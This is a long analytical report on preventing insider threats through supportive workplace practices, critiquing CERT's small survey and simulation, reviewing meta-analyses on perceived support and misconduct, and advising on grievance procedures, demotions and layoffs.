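Much of the data was missing. Only five of the 23 respondents (22 percent) answered every question, and 65 percent gave no usable answer on plagiarizing a co-worker. The analysts filled the gaps with multiple imputation, in which software predicts each missing answer from the available answers. They repeated the prediction five times so that the final result would reflect some of the uncertainty.

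Imputation can work well when the recorded answers explain who left a question blank. The team found one such pattern, in which respondents who skipped the wiretapping question typically had five years less experience at their organization than those who answered it. But imputation can go wrong if people skip a question because of the true answer, for instance to avoid revealing that wiretapping is common. The team can't rule this out from the data. Twenty-three responses are also very few for predicting answers to dozens of questions.

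Even with perfect data, the direction of cause would remain open. Misconduct may lower perceived support if, for example, an organization responds to a theft by tightening its monitoring and searching bags, which makes uninvolved employees feel less trusted. The size of the organization could also affect both, since a company with 50,000 employees will probably see more misconduct in total than one with 500 and may feel less personal to work for. The team reports no adjustment for size, industry or the amount of monitoring, even though closer monitoring will also detect more misconduct.

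The survey compared organizations, so it can't show that the employees who feel unsupported are the ones who misbehave. Because it measured perceptions rather than practices, it also can't show whether flexible hours or better-trained supervisors had changed anything at any of the 23 organizations.

The correlation is still some evidence for the theory, since a positive slope would have counted against it. The negative slope also agrees with the larger reviews of ordinary workplace misconduct that the team drew on. But 23 people's estimates give a reader who already doubted the theory little reason to change their mind.

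### A simulation that has its result built in

Moore and colleagues built a system dynamics model, a simulation that tracks how people or things move between groups over time, to illustrate how much better treatment might help. It divides about 1,000 employees into those who are satisfied with the organization and those who are not. Some of the dissatisfied become disgruntled, and a few of the disgruntled attack.

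The starting percentages came from two surveys. In a survey of US federal employees, satisfaction with the organization had stayed at about 55 percent for several years. The team counted the other 45 percent as dissatisfied, including anyone without a strong opinion. Gallup had found that about 18 percent of workers were "actively disengaged", meaning "more or less out to damage their company". The team counted these workers as disgruntled insiders.

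It then looked for plausible rates of movement that would reproduce those percentages. Each month, 10 percent of satisfied employees become dissatisfied, and 10 percent of dissatisfied employees become satisfied, excluding the 5 percent of the workforce who never do. Another 10 percent of the dissatisfied become disgruntled each month. Ninety percent of new hires are satisfied, compared with 20 percent of employees who leave.

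The number of incidents in the model also depends on the share of disgruntled employees who start an attack. The team set this share at 0.2 percent a year without citing a source, and the two surveys can't be used to estimate it. Raising it to 2 percent would barely change the model's percentages of satisfied, dissatisfied and disgruntled employees.

In the baseline run there are about 150 disgruntled employees, so the calculation is short:

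150 × 0.002 = 0.3 incidents a year

0.3 × 20 years = 6 incidents

(If 150 employees are 18 percent of the workforce, the simulated organization has about 830 people, a little fewer than the stated 1,000.)

The team then simulated a "50% satisfaction improvement" from the third month on, in which the rate at which employees become dissatisfied falls by half, from 10 to 5 percent a month, and the rate at which they become satisfied rises by half, from 10 to 15 percent. In the simulation, the number of incidents over 20 years drops from about six to three.

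A simplified version, without hiring, departures or the employees who are never satisfied, shows why attacks halve. When 10 percent of each group switches every month, the groups settle at equal sizes, so half the workforce is dissatisfied. With the new rates, the dissatisfied share settles at 25 percent, because 15 percent of that group equals 5 percent of the 75 percent who are satisfied. If a fixed share of the dissatisfied become disgruntled and a fixed share of the disgruntled attack, the number of attacks also halves.

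The halving therefore follows from the model's assumptions, whether or not support prevents attacks in real organizations. Moore, in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* (2017), concedes that the result "should not be surprising given the linear nature of our basic model". The 2016 report nevertheless describes the three incidents and the survey as validation of the model's structure. None of the inputs came from that survey, which did not measure job satisfaction because the team had found the available questions too generic.

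The reduction would be smaller if four of the six attackers belonged to the 5 percent whom nothing satisfies, as someone who thinks that predispositions matter most might expect. Better treatment would then prevent one of the remaining two attacks, and the total would fall only from six to five.

Moore and colleagues varied two of the inputs, the size of the improvement and the attack rate, which they moved between 0.1 and 0.4 percent a year. This shows how much the result depends on those inputs, but not which values are right. The assumed improvement is also optimistic, since it happens all at once and lasts almost 20 years. The federal workforce that the 55 percent came from had shown no such change. Moore expects real organizations to show some "policy resistance", but the model has no feedback loops that could represent it.

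### Where the modeled savings come from

The same improvement cuts yearly costs by 25 percent, from $6 million to $4.5 million by Moore's figures. Almost all of the saving comes from ordinary productivity, though a program manager could easily present it to executives as the result of fewer insider attacks.

The cost model has four inputs, all of them assumptions. A satisfied employee averages half a counterproductive work behavior a month, and a dissatisfied employee averages four times as many, or two a month. Each behavior costs $500 in lost productivity, and each serious insider incident costs $1 million. Under these assumptions, a satisfied employee costs the organization $3,000 a year in lost productivity, and a dissatisfied one costs $12,000.

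The table below applies these inputs to 1,000 employees, 55 percent of them satisfied, with 0.3 incidents a year. It assumes that the improvement halves both the number of dissatisfied employees and the number of incidents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied employees | 550 | 775 |
| Dissatisfied employees | 450 | 225 |
| Lost productivity per year | $7.05 million | $5.03 million |
| Serious incidents per year | 0.3 | 0.15 |
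| Cost of incidents per year | $0.30 million | $0.15 million |
| Total per year | $7.35 million | $5.18 million |

The total falls by about $2.2 million, or 30 percent. This is slightly more than the published 25 percent, probably because the table leaves out hiring, departures and the employees who are never satisfied. With 830 employees instead of 1,000, the same inputs give a starting cost of about $6.2 million, close to Moore's figure.

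Serious incidents account for only 4 percent of the starting cost. Halving them saves $150,000 a year, about 7 percent of the total saving. The rest comes from fewer everyday lapses, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that dissatisfied employees misbehave four times as often as satisfied ones. If they misbehaved only twice as often, the saving would be about 18 percent of the starting cost.

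The model also leaves out the cost of the supportive practices. It has no separate item for investigations, although the 2016 report's executive summary credits positive incentives with reducing investigative costs.

An executive who accepts these inputs has good reason to make employees more satisfied, but little of it comes from insider risk. Reducing that risk would justify spending at most $150,000 a year, or $150 per employee, at the organization in the table. An organization with more to lose would need to use its own figures. At 0.3 incidents a year, each incident would have to cost about $23.5 million to match the lost productivity, which is plausible for a company whose trade secrets are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

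### Later surveys and stronger claims

CERT does not appear to have repeated the 2016 survey with a larger sample, and no independent team seems to have replicated it. Moore, Cassidy and colleagues (2018) argued in *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* for combining positive and negative incentives, and warned that misconduct may recur if bad management provokes it. When Moore presented the evidence on support and insider threat in 2021, he used the same 23 responses and two slopes.

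CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, ran a follow-up survey of members of the same information-sharing group. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, a 2022 article by CERT staff, summarizes the results. Respondents had difficulty getting departments to collaborate and share data. They were also significantly concerned that relying too much on controls could infringe on employees' rights, lower productivity, undermine trust and drive valued people away.

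Program staff are well placed to notice such side effects, so their concern deserves some weight. But they were giving their views on controls, and the article's summary of the survey contains no new estimate of whether organizations with better-supported employees have less misconduct.

Microsoft supported a CyLab survey, possibly the same one, and cites it in a blog post about how the company can help reduce insider risk. Most organizations in that survey had more than five malicious insider incidents in the previous year, while the simulated organization has one about every three years. At the simulation's attack rate of 0.2 percent, five incidents a year would require 2,500 disgruntled employees in a workforce of almost 14,000. The surveyed organizations may be that large, or they may have counted minor incidents that the simulation leaves out. Either way, the real attack rate could be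 very different from the simulation's.

A separate survey report from Microsoft (2022) scored insider-risk programs on how "holistic" they were. Programs with higher scores were more likely to emphasize positive deterrents, and their practitioners considered organizational support vital. The finding shows that some practitioners believe in the approach. It doesn't replicate CERT's result, because it concerns what programs emphasize and how practitioners explain their programs' success, not whether better-supported employees do less harm.

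CERT's growing confidence shows in *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, which says the 2016 survey showed that organizations with higher perceived support "display lower levels of insider misbehavior". It doesn't mention that 23 people estimated both the support and the misbehavior. It also cites the 2016 study for the claim that neglecting positive deterrence "leads to higher base rates of insider incidents", but the survey could not establish a causal effect and the simulation assumed one. A program manager could accurately cite the study as showing that, at 23 organizations, the insider-risk staff who rated support higher also tended to report less misconduct.

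An experiment could help settle the question of cause. In 2017, Moore listed one on perceived support and insider threat as future research, but CERT does not seem to have published it. The 2022 article argues that the existing literature is convincing enough for organizations to adopt the practices now. This claim may be right, particularly for practices that are cheap and worthwhile for other reasons, but most of its support has to come from research outside CERT.

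## What wider research says about support, fairness and misconduct

Psychologists outside CERT have studied the same question for decades, mostly among employees in ordinary jobs. They typically ask people how supported or fairly treated they feel and how often they break rules, misuse the employer's property or mistreat colleagues. Feeling supported or fairly treated is consistently but modestly related to misconduct, and researchers know much less about why.

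### How strong the relationship is

In the meta-analysis *Perceived Organizational Support* (2015), Kurtessis and Eisenberger pooled many studies and found an average correlation of -0.21 between perceived support and counterproductive work behavior aimed at the organization. Correlations range from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, and a negative value here means that employees who feel more supported tend to misbehave less.

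Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) found slightly stronger correlations for fairness in a review of 493 samples, only some of which measured misconduct. They split interactional justice into interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) and informational justice (honest and adequate explanations).

| What employees perceived | Corrected correlation with misconduct | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
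| Support (misconduct toward the organization) | -0.21 | 14 | 4,315 |
| Support (misconduct toward individuals) | -0.19 | 7 | 1,860 |
| Procedural justice | -0.28 | 30 | 6,455 |
| Distributive justice | -0.26 | 24 | 5,112 |
| Interpersonal justice | -0.24 | 10 | 2,043 |

Informational justice had the strongest correlation, at -0.29, but the four correlations differ too little to show that explanations matter more than procedures.

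The researchers corrected all these figures to estimate how strong each relationship would be if the questionnaires had no random error. The raw averages are a little weaker (-0.18 for support and misconduct toward the organization) and closer to what a program would find in its own survey.

The correlations also vary between workplaces. For procedural justice, Colquitt and colleagues estimate that the correlation lies between -0.47 and -0.09 in 80 percent of settings. Fairness therefore seems to matter much more in some organizations than in others, though the correlation is negative in nearly all of them. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, so journals' preference for positive findings probably doesn't explain the relationship.

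Support and fairness overlap in the data as well as in their definitions. Kurtessis and Eisenberger report a correlation of 0.66 between procedural justice and perceived support, so the benefit of improving both is unlikely to equal the sum of the two separate benefits.

There is less evidence linking job engagement to misconduct. Wilmar Schaufeli's *New meta-analysis on job demands, resources, outcomes and work engagement* summarizes 113 samples with 119,420 people. Engagement correlates 0.60 with job satisfaction and 0.63 with commitment, but neither is a measure of misconduct. Even if engaged people are more satisfied and satisfied people behave better, engaged people may not behave any better than others.

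Later reviews are mostly larger but address different, related questions. *A Meta-Analysis of Interpersonal and Organizational Workplace Deviance Research* (2021) covers 235 samples and 66,990 people. By comparison, the 14 studies on perceived support look like a small evidence base. Zhong and colleagues (2024) combined 471 samples from 36 countries to study why aggression at work harms the performance and conduct of the people who experience it. They tested five explanations: a sense of injustice, poorer relationships, strain, negative emotion and how people see themselves. If strain causes some of the harm, a good appeals procedure will not undo all the damage a bullying manager does. The newest review, *Investigation of the relationship between organizational cynicism and counterproductive work behaviors* (Çivilidağ, Durmaz and Uslu, 2025), covers 22 studies of cynicism toward the employer,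 which presumably overlaps with low perceived support.

### What the correlation means for 1,000 employees

Suppose an organization ranks its 1,000 employees by how supported they feel and splits them into two halves of 500. It then ranks them by how much they misbehave and splits them again. If support and misconduct were unrelated, half of the less-supported employees would fall in the worse-behaved half. If both scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is -0.21, the share is slightly higher:

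0.5 + arcsin(0.21) / π = 0.57

Fifty-seven percent of employees who feel less supported are in the worse-behaved half, compared with 43 percent of those who feel better supported. A manager who guessed someone's conduct from their perceived support would do only a little better than a coin toss.

The gap is wider among the worst-behaved employees. On the same assumptions, about 33 of the worst 50 would come from the half who feel less supported, about twice as many as the 17 from the other half.

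If low support caused this entire difference, and the organization made the less-supported half feel as supported as the other half, about 17 of the 50 would no longer behave badly enough to count, a reduction of one third. CERT's simulation assumed an improvement that halved insider attacks. The survey evidence implies a smaller effect on ordinary misconduct, even with a change in attitudes that few organizations could achieve.

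These numbers are rough. Most people admit to very little misconduct, so real scores are skewed, and the calculation also assumes that the correlation is causal.

### Treatment or temperament

Personality may explain why some people both feel unsupported and behave badly. Berry, Ones and Sackett (2007), in *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates*, found that misconduct was more closely related to personality than to perceived fairness. Personality also affects how supported people feel. Kurtessis and Eisenberger use a correlation of -0.43 between perceived support and negative affectivity, the tendency to experience emotions such as anger and anxiety.

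Perceived support reflects more than mood, though. When Kurtessis and Eisenberger predicted it from several factors at once, perceived fairness had about twice the weight of negative affectivity. This somewhat strengthens the case for better treatment, but employees rated both fairness and support themselves, and a resentful person may rate both low.

According to the theory of reciprocity, people who feel mistreated by their organization should retaliate against it more than against their colleagues. Kurtessis and Eisenberger predicted this, but support had nearly the same correlation with misconduct against the organization (-0.21) as with misconduct against colleagues (-0.19). Helpful behavior fits the theory much better, since support correlates 0.40 with helping the organization and only 0.19 with helping individuals.

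Kurtessis and Eisenberger suggest that employees hold back from retaliating because the organization has so much power to punish them. If they are right, controls already prevent some of the harm that grievances would otherwise cause. But a general tendency to misbehave would also produce two similar correlations. R. S. Dalal reported in 2005 that people who mistreat colleagues also tend to harm the organization, and Berry and colleagues confirmed this with a correlation of 0.62. The data do not show which explanation is better.

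There is a little evidence on whether support works mainly by creating goodwill or by preventing grievances. In Kurtessis and Eisenberger's review, broken promises were more strongly related to perceived support (-0.67) than kept promises were (0.42). Colquitt and colleagues cite a 2009 study by D. A. Jones in which the desire for revenge accounted for the relationship between injustice and misconduct. Both results suggest that organizations get more security from not wronging employees than from being generous to them. Keeping promises might still make employees more careful with data, but neither result addresses this.

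### Who reports the misconduct, and when

Most of these studies rely on employees to report their own misconduct. Contented employees may be more eager to look good, and angry ones may be more willing to admit misconduct, which would make the relationship look stronger than it is. Underreporting alone would not create a false relationship if everyone did it equally.

Three studies in Kurtessis and Eisenberger's review, with 1,231 people in total, used supervisors' ratings of misconduct rather than self-reports. The correlation between support and misconduct was -0.18, compared with -0.22 for self-reports. The similar result is reassuring because different people rated the support and the misconduct. It is not conclusive, since supervisors miss a lot of misconduct, and a supervisor who dislikes someone may both support that person less and rate them more harshly.

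Absence and lateness are easier to verify than most misconduct, and perceived support is almost unrelated to either. Its correlation with absence, which the support questionnaire was originally meant to predict, is -0.07. Its correlation with lateness is zero, though that figure comes from only four studies.

Intentions are also a poor guide to behavior. Perceived support correlates -0.50 with the intention to quit but only -0.21 with quitting. A study that measures whether employees intend to misuse data could overstate the benefit of support in the same way.

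Most of the surveys also collected each person's answers only once, so, like CERT's survey, they can't show what came first. Repeated surveys of the same people could show whether misconduct follows a drop in perceived fairness, but Colquitt and colleagues left out such studies because they considered it inappropriate to mix those results with comparisons between individuals.

### Minor acts and serious ones

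The misconduct scales that Colquitt and colleagues reviewed mostly cover rule breaking, misuse of resources, aggression, gossip, sabotage and theft, with a few items on absence or lateness. Sabotage and theft are rare compared with gossip, so the more common acts probably account for most of the correlation.

Whether the results apply to serious insiders depends on how they differ from other employees. They may be at the far end of the same range as everyone else, with stronger grievances and fewer inhibitions. In that case, support should matter more for serious acts than for minor ones. If the bell curve held that far out, about 77 percent of the worst-behaved 0.1 percent of employees would come from the less-supported half of the workforce.

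Serious insiders may instead have different motives, in which case this calculation is irrelevant to them. CERT's IT saboteurs, most of whom wanted revenge, look more like extreme cases of ordinary misconduct than do planted workers or spies who acted for money or another country. The misconduct surveys are therefore more relevant to an organization that fears sabotage than to one that fears espionage.

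### Theft measured in shops and restaurants

Some researchers have studied employee theft without relying on self-reports. *Feeling Good at Work* (Challinger, 1995) summarizes an analysis of a 1992 survey of American retailers. Stores lost less inventory when they paid sales staff more, offered salary incentives, shared profits, had low turnover and promoted managers from within. An article in Security Magazine describes another retail study, which linked higher relative wages to less employee theft. Its author, Chen, warns that shoplifting can also cause inventory losses. Shops in quiet neighborhoods might have both less shoplifting and staff who stay longer, which would produce some of the link between low turnover and lower losses.

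Higher pay could also reduce theft without making anyone feel valued. A well-paid cashier has more to lose by getting caught, which is ordinary deterrence, and a shop that pays well can be more selective in hiring. The retail results are therefore ambiguous evidence for positive deterrence.

*Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed employees at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem about theft they had observed. They reported less theft where they considered procedures fair. Distributive justice, interactional justice and job satisfaction did not help explain theft once the analysis included procedural justice and the degree to which employees considered stealing deviant. This is somewhat at odds with the retail studies, because fair pay is a matter of distributive justice. But people who consider outcomes fair usually consider procedures fair too (Colquitt and colleagues put the correlation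 at 0.61), so a survey at 18 restaurants could easily attribute an effect of both to just one.

### Trials that taught people to act fairly

The best test of positive deterrence would be to train some supervisors but not others, then compare how their staff behave. In the best-known study showing that the way employees are treated affects theft, Greenberg (1990) found that employees stole more after a pay cut, but the increase was smaller where managers explained the cut with care. The people running insider-risk programs need to know whether training supervisors in normal times reduces misconduct, which is a slightly different question.

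Daniel Skarlicki and Gary Latham tested such training in a labor union in 1996. They taught union leaders the principles of organizational justice and found that members showed more citizenship behavior, meaning helpful acts that nobody requires of them. FORRT's *Increasing citizenship behavior within a labor union*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, which the same two researchers published in 1997. The union members in the replication were also shareholders of the company.

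These trials did not target misconduct, and more helpfulness does not guarantee less harm. Perceived support correlates about twice as strongly with helping the organization as with harming it. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that refraining from harm may depend less on social exchange than helping does. The training might therefore have affected theft less than helpfulness, or not at all. Union leaders also have a different relationship with members than supervisors have with staff, because they do not usually set members' pay or decide whether to fire them.

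*Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* reports a larger trial that randomly assigned training in procedural justice among 1,854 Mexico City police officers. The training improved the officers' perceptions of policing and their behavior in the field. Because assignment was random, the trained officers are unlikely to have simply been fairer to begin with. An employer might hope for a similar change in supervisors, but the trial concerned how officers treated citizens. It did not test whether employees steal less or break fewer rules when their supervisors become fairer.

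Experimental evidence also suggests how unfairness could lead to misconduct. Colquitt and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Weiss, Suckow and Cropanzano in which the fairness of a procedure, along with how favorable its outcome was, affected people's happiness, pride, anger and guilt. Anger gives people an impulse to attack, so it could plausibly lead to misconduct.

Each of these studies supports part of the argument. Training can make people in authority act more fairly, unfair procedures can make people angry, and training leaders in fairness can make members more helpful. None of the training trials followed the whole sequence from a supervisor's training to any effect on employee misconduct.

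### Studies of information security

Research on insider threats to information has focused on deterrence, technical safeguards and awareness. Safa and Abroshan (2025) also wanted to consider workplace conditions. In *Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider Threats*, they tested whether eight factors shape employees' attitudes toward preventing insider threats, and whether those attitudes influence what employees intend to do.

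Job satisfaction, job security, security training and personal norms all helped. So did affective commitment (liking the organization and feeling part of it) and normative commitment (staying out of a sense of duty). Continuance commitment, which means people stay because they would lose too much by leaving, had no significant effect. These results agree with CERT's view that people who are loyal by choice are safer than people who feel stuck.

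Perceived organizational support had no significant effect either. This is weaker evidence against CERT's theory than it first appears, because Safa and Abroshan's model also includes job satisfaction and affective commitment, which correlate with support at 0.65 and 0.69 in Kurtessis and Eisenberger's review. The model therefore estimates the effect of support among employees who are equally satisfied and committed. If support works by making people satisfied and committed, as the theory implies, its effect would appear in the estimates for those two attitudes.

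The study still provides no positive evidence for support, and its outcomes are not close measures of theft or sabotage. Employees who say they intend to protect data may not do so, just as many who intend to quit never leave. The threat of punishment was not among the eight factors, so the results also can't show whether better treatment prevents more abuse than sanctions do.

### Grading three claims

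There is good evidence that employees who feel supported commit less minor misconduct. The relationship appears across many workplaces, in both supervisors' ratings and self-reports, and the results for fairness are consistent with it. However, it is too weak to identify which employees are likely to misbehave.

The evidence that raising support reduces misconduct is limited. Greenberg's study and the training trials suggest that better treatment more likely than not has some effect, plausibly by reducing anger and the desire for revenge. But the trials measured helpfulness or the trainees' own conduct, and temperament could explain part of the correlation in the surveys. A program manager should expect a smaller benefit than the one-third reduction in the example above.

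There is almost no direct evidence that raising support reduces serious insider incidents. The case for support depends on extending results for minor acts to rare, serious ones, which is more reasonable for revenge-driven sabotage than for espionage. Lower turnover could help even if nobody's motives change, because there would be fewer former employees with a grudge and a working password. In 15 studies with 7,933 people, those who felt more supported were less likely to leave, and former employees committed more than half of the sabotage in CERT's 49 cases.

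## Choosing and introducing supportive practices

The evidence justifies looking for real grievances and fixing those first, especially where the fix is cheap or would pay for itself by keeping people from leaving. It is too weak to justify spending heavily on support for everyone to prevent sabotage.

CERT has published a roadmap for this work and a checklist, Practice 21 of its *Common Sense Guide*. In the 2018 edition, the CERT National Insider Threat Center listed fairness (including fair pay), rewards for performance, respectful communication, and personal and professional support. It also recommended hiring people who share the organization's values. In the seventh edition, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) kept Practice 21 but changed its checklist to four tasks: communicating the organization's values, rewarding performance by transparent criteria, expecting respectful communication,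 and maintaining an employee assistance program.

The newer checklist no longer mentions pay scales or professional development, and neither version includes a grievance procedure. A manager could complete every item and still leave employees with no way to contest an unfair decision. The 2016 report by Moore and colleagues has a fuller list of practices to choose from.

The roadmap, which CERT staff published in 2022, gives an order for the work. Slightly condensed, it has six steps:

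1. Win over human resources (HR) and line managers.
2. List the supportive practices that already exist.
3. Find out where employees feel least supported.
4. Choose changes that address those problems and fit with the organization's controls.
5. Set goals for supervisors, then train and reward them for carrying out the changes.
6. Review the results and start again.

Programs that skip to the fourth step risk buying something that nobody needed.

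### Who should own the work

An insider-risk office can't raise salaries, change shifts or overrule a bad appraisal, so it needs to involve HR and line managers from the start. CERT's staff expect some HR departments to resist getting involved with insider threats. The better argument to make to HR is that these practices improve retention and performance, which are already HR's job. The insider-risk office can also offer information HR may lack, such as an anonymized summary of past incidents that shows which ones followed a dispute at work.

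Line managers may need a different argument. Gardner and colleagues warn that managers can be more comfortable imposing constraints than trying to improve satisfaction, which is less tangible. A specific request, such as to answer every complaint within ten working days, is easier to accept than a request to be supportive.

The head of HR or another executive with authority over working conditions should be responsible for the practices, and line managers should carry them out. The insider-risk office should only advise, because employees would have good reason to distrust engagement work run by an office that might later investigate them.

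At firms that handle classified information, the conflict is partly legal. DCSA (2026) reminds contractors and their cleared employees that they must report adverse information that could affect a colleague's eligibility for access. Someone who mentions gambling debts at a wellbeing session run by security could put their clearance at risk. Moving the session to HR doesn't remove the duty, so whoever runs it should tell participants beforehand what staff have to report.

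CERT's roadmap suggests that new programs survey employees about supportive practices under the name "employee engagement offerings". The name is harmless if HR runs the survey for ordinary reasons. But if the insider-risk office commissioned it without saying so, employees who found out could reasonably conclude that the survey was a form of monitoring. It is safer to tell employees who will see their answers and to give the insider-risk office only summaries. The office should not receive individual survey answers, counseling records or complaints unless they contain a credible threat of serious harm or the law requires a report.

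This ownership is separate from the threat management teams that CISA now recommends, which handle people who cause concern. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes four phases, plan, organize, execute and maintain, and says the team encourages employees to report concerns during the organizing phase. According to HSToday's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Organizations to Take Action Against Insider Threats*, CISA official Steve Casapulla urged leaders to draw on several departments and build "a culture of trust" in which people feel able to speak up. An HR manager can sit on such a team and also work on pay and appraisals, but the team itself shouldn't run pay and appraisals.

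### Finding where support is weakest

The inventory should include details about each practice, such as who is eligible, how many people use it, whether remote workers can use it and whether a supervisor can refuse it. Staff should then check whether employees have heard of it. Similarly, Moore and colleagues suggest that where an employer can't offer high salaries, it may help to make sure employees know what their benefits are worth.

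To find the weak spots, HR can start with information it already has, such as exit interviews, complaints, turnover by unit and past staff surveys. US federal agencies can use the annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey. Small group discussions can then explain the numbers. CERT's staff advise looking closely at negative answers even when the organization does well overall, because a small pocket of bad management can raise the risk. (How to design such a survey is a separate problem.)

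### What each practice does and costs

The table below groups the practices that Moore and colleagues recommend into seven areas. The costs are rough judgments because CERT's guides do not include cost figures for the practices.

| Practice area | What managers do | How it should reduce grievance | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pay and appraisal | Compare pay within the organization and with the industry; judge people in similar jobs by the same criteria | Fewer people feel cheated, and those who get less can see why | Raises for underpaid staff, often the largest expense |
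| Recognition tied to performance | Publish the criteria for promotions and awards; let colleagues nominate each other | People who lose out have less reason to suspect favoritism | Awards and higher salaries after promotion |
| Honest communication | Set expectations early, explain decisions and admit mistakes | Fewer false hopes and rumors | Managers' time |
| Supportive supervision | Balance workloads, provide resources and respond flexibly to family or medical needs | Trouble at home is less likely to turn into a dispute at work | Training, supervisors' time and temporary cover |
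| Working conditions | Review hours, location, leave and physical surroundings | Long-standing annoyances go away | Anything from nothing to extra staff |
| Confidential assistance | Offer impartial help with personal and work problems | Stress eases before it combines with a grudge | A yearly contract and time off to use it |
| Grievance procedures | Let employees contest decisions before someone impartial | Angry people have a legitimate way to get a decision changed | Investigations, and the cost of correcting bad decisions |

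Fairness should usually come first. Moore and colleagues cite research in which fair treatment influenced perceived support more than any other factor. An employer with an arbitrary promotion system should fix it before buying anything new.

Moore and colleagues suggest a separate technical career track, because in many technical organizations the only way to advance is to become a manager, which doesn't suit every engineer or the people they end up managing. They also recommend limiting how many projects one person works on, since constant switching can make a job miserable, and opening special projects to everyone who performs well.

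One recommendation for supporting employees who are struggling is to build on what is going well instead of dwelling on failures. This is sensible unless the supervisor is so encouraging that the employee doesn't realize the job is in danger. That creates a false expectation, and a dismissal will then come as a shock.

### Why voluntary help counts for more

According to Moore and colleagues, perceived support rises most when management helps employees by choice rather than because a contract or regulation requires it. This is because people judge an employer's attitude by what it does when it has a choice. If the law requires ten days of leave for a family emergency, granting them shows only that the employer obeys the law. A supervisor who offers two more days shows some concern for the employee.

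Employees can draw this conclusion only if they know the help was voluntary, so Moore and colleagues advise managers to say so. One plain sentence is enough, and a manager who keeps mentioning the favor will seem to be demanding gratitude.

Voluntary help can look like favoritism, because a supervisor who can grant extra leave can also refuse it to someone unpopular. It can also raise expectations that the organization later fails to meet, as in CERT's model of IT sabotage.

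An organization can avoid most of this by adopting the policy voluntarily but applying it consistently. For example, it might offer more leave than the law requires, publish the eligibility rules, and let employees appeal a refusal. If the benefit is a trial, managers should announce the end date at the start.

### Grievance procedures that people will use

One of CERT's cases shows what can happen when a complaint goes unanswered. A systems administrator found a security flaw in his company's email service and reported it to management, which did nothing. He eventually resigned, and six months later he used an email account the company had never disabled to tell 5,600 customers about the flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and the damage to its reputation soon put it out of business.

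Closing the account would have blocked this attack, but answering the original report would also have fixed the flaw, or at least given the administrator a reason for leaving it unfixed. Joshua Schulte's case is a similar warning, because he believed the CIA had ignored his complaints.

Moore and colleagues call for fair procedures for grievances and conflicts but don't specify the steps. The principles of procedural justice suggest the following design:

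1. The employee can complain to a supervisor or, if the complaint is about the supervisor, to a named person outside the unit.
2. That person confirms receipt within a few days and gives a date for the decision.
3. Someone who had no part in the original decision hears both sides and checks the facts.
4. The employee receives a written answer with reasons, even if the answer is no.
5. The employee can appeal once to a more senior person.
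6. HR checks several months later that nobody has retaliated.

Moore and colleagues also recommend letting people comment anonymously if they are afraid to come forward. Anonymous comments work for general problems, like a dangerous shift pattern, but they work badly for a disputed promotion, because nobody can investigate it without knowing who was passed over.

Complaints should stay out of the insider-risk office's files unless they contain a threat or evidence of a crime. A grievance may well be a warning sign, but employees who learn that complaining makes them suspects will stop complaining. The organization would then lose both the warning and the chance to resolve the problem.

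A procedure also has to change some decisions. If fifty employees appeal over three years and all of them lose, other employees will notice. An organization that receives no complaints should check whether employees know about the procedure and trust it before treating that as a good sign.

### Demotions and poor performance

Demoted employees need particular attention because they usually keep some of their access, as Davis Lu did. CERT describes a programmer at a financial institution who planted a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage when certain conditions are met) shortly after managers put him on a performance improvement plan. The bomb deleted or changed 50,000 financial records, which the institution restored from backups.

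Before announcing a demotion, the manager should decide exactly which duties and privileges will change. The employee should hear the reasons in person, along with how to appeal and what would lead to reinstatement, if that is possible. Access should change the same day. The manager should meet the employee again within a week or two, because people often think of questions and objections only after the first conversation.

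A good explanation sometimes comes too late. In another CERT case, an administrative assistant saw a newspaper advertisement for a job much like her own, with her manager's contact details. The owner's wife told her that the job was at a different company. The assistant apparently didn't believe it, and on Sunday night she went to the office and deleted the company's data, which had no backups. The owner could easily have told her about the advertisement before it appeared. Even that might not have stopped her, since the court later ordered her to attend anger management classes.

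### Layoffs and departures

Most departures are routine. Security Management's *The Importance of Planning, Communication, and Dignity in Employee Terminations* cites an official estimate of more than 164,000 job separations a day in the United States in August 2025. Treating everyone who leaves as a danger would insult many people for little benefit.

The Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024) rates retirements and ordinary resignations as low risk, layoffs as moderate, and removals for misconduct or poor performance as high. It allows assessors to raise or lower the level according to the person's behavior. This adjustment matters in cases like that of CERT's email administrator, whose voluntary resignation would probably have counted as low risk. Assessors should therefore ask whether a departing employee has an unresolved complaint.

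The committee, which writes security guidance for US civilian agencies, recommends that at least two people conduct the meeting in a private place away from the employee's colleagues. They should give the reason clearly, listen, and avoid arguing. They should also hand over written information on final pay, severance and health benefits, because few people absorb details at such a moment. The committee suggests extending benefits where possible to ease the transition.

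Its advice also covers physical safety, such as choosing a room near an exit and keeping bags outside. These precautions can feel like an accusation. An employer can reduce that feeling by using the same routine for everyone at a given risk level and telling them so.

For moderate and high-risk departures, the committee wants access to end close to the time of the meeting. This includes layoffs, so an employer that gives two months' notice may have to pay people for those months without letting them log in. Managers should explain that the rule covers everyone in the layoff.

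Administrators and programmers may have left something behind that cutting off their access won't remove, like Lu's kill switch, so somebody should review scheduled tasks, recent code and shared passwords before the meeting. Gardner and colleagues also advise checking at least 30 days of a person's activity before and after departure, and 90 days if the data exists.

HR and security need to plan together. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns of mixed messages when HR says "Goodbye" but security says "Get out!" For mass layoffs, SecurityInfoWatch's *How to assess security's role in mass terminations* recommends that HR deliver the news and note any threats, and that security staff help assess them. It also suggests reviewing disciplinary records beforehand to rank employees by risk. Most people ranked as high-risk would never have done any harm, so managers should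 use the ranking to decide how carefully to prepare, but be equally polite to everyone.

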